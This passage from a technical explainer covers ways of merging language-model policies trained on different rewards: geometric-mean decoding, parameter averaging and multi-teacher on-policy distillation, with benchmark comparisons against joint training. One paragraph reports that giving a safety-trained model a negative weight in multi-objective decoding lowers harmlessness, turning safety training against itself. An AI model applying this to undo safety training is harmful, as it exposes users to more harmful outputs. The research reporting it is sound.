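Rescaling one source's reward still changes the merged policy. If resident 2's reward is five times as large and β stays at 2, the geometric mean gives B a probability of 62 per cent and C 38 per cent, and resident 1's return falls from 7.1 to 3.0. The designer can cancel the change by multiplying β by five when training resident 2's model, because the model depends only on the ratio of reward to β. In general, a source's effective weight in the product is wᵢ/βᵢ, so setting the strength of each model's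 penalty implicitly changes the weights.

### What the separate models can't show

Without a penalty, the first model always plays A and the second always plays B, whether C is worth 8 or 3 to each resident. Shi and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method given only the trained models can always find the best compromise.

The penalty solves this in theory because it keeps every plan's probability above zero. Each model then chooses C 27 per cent of the time if C is worth 8 and 3 per cent if C is worth 3, so we can work out the rewards from these probabilities. In practice, training may make an answer so rare that the model never samples it again, and its exact probability is then a poor guide to its reward. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, but it depends on the largest error in any answer's log probability, which can be large for answers the model never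 samples during training.

With the geometric mean, one badly informed model can also veto a good answer. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent and another gives it one in a million, the arithmetic mean keeps it at 45 per cent, but the geometric mean reduces it to 0.3 per cent when there is only one wrong answer. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness and a matching strength. When one model is confident and the others give every answer a similar probability, the geometric mean can preserve more of the confident model's preference than the arithmetic mean does. A veto may be welcome if it comes from a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but it is harmful if that model is simply wrong.

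### Multiplying one word at a time

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, works token by token because normalising the product over whole answers would require a list of every possible answer, which is impossible to make. At each step, it runs all the models on the text so far. For each possible next token, it raises each model's probability to that model's chosen weight and multiplies the results, then it picks the token with the largest product. A user can change the weights without any training but must run all the models at once.

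This is only an approximation. Suppose each answer in the television example has two words. The first is "separate" or "shared". After "separate", the second word is A or B, and after "shared" it is always C. Both models start with "separate" 73 per cent of the time, so their geometric mean does too. After "separate", one model almost always continues with A and the other with B, so the geometric mean gives each a probability of one half. Sampling each word this way picks C 27 per cent of the time and returns 5.8, no better than the mixture. Always taking the most likely word never produces C.

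The exact rule also accounts for how much the models agree about what follows the first word. For each first word, it multiplies the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for that word by the sum, over all endings, of the geometric mean of their probabilities for each ending. That sum is 1 after "shared" and 0.16 after "separate", and including it brings C back to 69 per cent. No correction would have been needed if the first word had determined the whole plan.

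*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes the same error in the control of simulated bodies. Multiplying policies at each step is over-optimistic because it assumes that the agent can later earn the best return for both tasks at once. The paper adds a correction, learned from how much the policies will disagree in future, that in principle restores the best policy for the weighted reward. The agent has to learn this correction for each setting of the weights, which becomes much harder with more than two tasks.

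Shi and colleagues also allow negative weights, as long as the total is 1. They combined a model trained to give better answers with one trained to give safer answers. Changing the weights from 1 on the first model and 0 on the second to 5 and −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9 and left helpfulness about the same. Someone with access to both models' probabilities can therefore use the safety training to produce a more harmful system.

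### Averaging parameters

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) merge the models before using them. They start from one pretrained model, train a copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters with chosen weights. The resulting single network takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies.

The first working hypothesis is that, for every reward, the averaged network scores at least the weighted average of the separate networks' scores, and so does at least as well as the mixture. The second is that varying the weights produces the best trade-offs that training can reach.

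A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so it isn't obvious why averaging parameters should work. One explanation is that small changes in parameters have nearly linear effects. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and averaging the logits of several models gives the normalised geometric mean of their probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that if the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that for other small changes, combining parameters approximately adds the rewards implied by the models' training.

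The approximation can fail badly for larger changes. In a language model, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Reversing the signs of both therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the reversed model with the original sets both matrices to zero. Such mismatches are unlikely when the models share a starting point. Even so, Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no average of the models' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward.

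Averaging also weakens models that specialize in different prompts. Suppose five models each differ from the reference only on prompts in their own field. With equal weights, the geometric mean on a mathematics prompt gives the mathematics model a weight of 1/5 and the reference 4/5, which is the same as training with a penalty five times as strong. Adding the models' changes to the reference instead of averaging them keeps the full effect. Many merging methods do this, usually scaling the changes by a factor somewhat below 1 to limit interference.

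### One student and several teachers

Developers of current models often merge specialists by training a student to imitate them. The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student learns from answers it has written itself. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, sets out three stages:

1. Train a general model on example questions and answers. This is the student.
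2. Train specialist teachers separately on tasks such as mathematics, coding, search and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning.
3. Let the student answer prompts from all these areas. For every token, compute log(teacher's probability / student's probability), using the teacher for that prompt's area, and use the result as the token's advantage. By default, Xiaomi also adds a multiple of the ordinary advantage from a reward for the finished answer.

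After the third stage, the student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. The table shows one of those 8 and the three benchmarks where the student trailed the best teacher the most.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
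| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On web search, the student recovered less than a third of the teacher's advantage, although the report claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all areas. In creative writing, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student, so distillation made the student worse at it.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several other models trained with the approach, including DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 was trained with it, using a frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher to limit drift.

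In theory, distillation can also find compromises. If teacher i is the penalised optimum for reward Rᵢ, then

KL(π, πᵢ) = constant − (E[Rᵢ] − β × KL(π, π_ref)) / β.

Reducing this divergence between the student π and the teacher is therefore the same as training the student on the teacher's reward with the original penalty. Di and colleagues prove that, for any set of teachers, a student that minimises the weighted average of these divergences arrives at the geometric mean, which is the compromise. They also show that minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(πᵢ, π), leads to the arithmetic mean, which is the mixture.

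Released models mostly don't use this property, because each prompt has only one teacher. *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, assigns each of the student's attempts to one of four specialists according to the type of task. Distillation then combines skills across prompts, without seeking a compromise between specialists on any one prompt. This works well for mathematics and coding, which rarely conflict in the same answer, but is less suitable when helpfulness and safety conflict in a single request. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with another trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It selects the teacher by task family, so whoever writes the selection rule also decides which expert's judgement applies to a borderline request.

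### When the specialists have drifted apart

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested merging on six specialists that had moved far from their common starting point, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The specialists covered areas such as perception, general reasoning and business tasks, and scored 73.7 on average, compared with 70.1 for the starting model.

| Method | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
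|---|---|---|
| Averaging all parameters | 71.0 | 24% |
| Best of three parameter-merging methods | 71.6 | 42% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 71.2 | 30% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 73.0 | 80% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 73.6 | 97% |

One method averages the parameters of the specialist models and uses the result as the starting point for distillation, with the specialists as teachers. The averaged model is a poor final model, but its likely next tokens overlap more with the teachers' tokens, so it can learn more easily from their corrections. The student then trains mainly on questions that a specialist answered better than the starting model did.

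Liang and colleagues also prevent longer answers from giving one teacher more weight. The general-reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and the perception answers 1,100, so averaging the loss over all tokens would give the reasoning teacher about five times as much influence per question. They instead average the loss within each answer, then across each teacher's questions, and finally across teachers.

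The percentages exaggerate the differences, because the whole gain is only 3.6 points. A final refinement stage raised the recovered share from 91 to 97 per cent, but the average score rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the benchmarks are internal to the company, and there is no jointly trained model for comparison.

### Merged and jointly trained models compared

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers chose distillation because they found it hard to get good results in several fields with joint reinforcement learning, even when they carefully tuned the balance. Results from controlled comparisons are more mixed.

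Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, used four specialists with about 4 billion parameters to teach a student with about 8 billion on logic, text-manipulation and number puzzles. Their method trains the student directly on the rewards and uses the teachers only to speed up learning, because plain distillation would hold the larger student back by making it copy weaker teachers. It amplifies the part of each student update that lies along the direction in which training moved the teacher. The student reached the teachers' level with 55 per cent fewer updates than joint training and eventually outperformed all four. However, the comparison counts only the student's updates and excludes the training of the teachers.

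Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use from two Qwen3 models. They compared three ways to cover all five areas with one model: merging parameters by adding 0.6 times each specialist's change to the original model, distilling the specialists into one student, and training a model on all five areas together.

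| Test and model size | Original model | Specialist for each area | Merged parameters | Distillation | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks, 4B | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| Average of eight benchmarks, 8B | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2025, 8B | 19.0 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following), 8B | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 42.8 | 37.9 |

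The methods have similar average scores, and the best one depends on model size, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ more. Mathematics, science and coding help each other, so joint training can beat the mathematics specialist. Training in the other areas does little for instruction following, and only distillation kept nearly all of the instruction-following specialist's gain.

Joint training used about 60% of the computation needed to train all the specialists. Once the specialists existed, distillation used less than 20% of that amount, and merging parameters took only minutes. Joint training therefore needs the least computation if a developer has no specialists yet.

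McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on easy tasks in simulated phone and computer apps and another on medium ones, then compared two ways of merging the specialists against joint training on both sets of tasks. The original model completed 6.6 per cent of 168 test tasks. All the trained models completed between 12 and 16 per cent, and the differences among them were not statistically significant, though a test this small could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also compared merging and joint training, across five areas, and reports that joint training performed about as well as merging while using 58 per cent of the computation.

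In most of these studies, each prompt comes from one area and has its own reward, so the rewards seldom conflict on the same answer. Two older studies are closer to the television example because several rewards score every answer.

Shi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on separate rewards. For summaries scored on quality and faithfulness, multi-objective decoding generally gave better trade-offs than parameter averaging or joint training. For an assistant scored on harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding beat parameter averaging but did worse than joint training. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than parameter averaging's.

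Rame and colleagues compared averaging with joint training on summaries scored for completeness and factual accuracy, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained one model on each reward and averaged the two in many proportions, while joint training needed a new run for each weighting of the rewards. At every weighting, the averaged model did better than the corresponding mixture would have done. They measured how far each method fell short of an ideal result by the area between that result and the method's trade-off curve, so smaller is better. The areas for averaging and joint training were 0.367 and 0.340 respectively on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. Averaging therefore came close to joint training even where the two rewards competed over the same summary, though only learned reward models scored the summaries.
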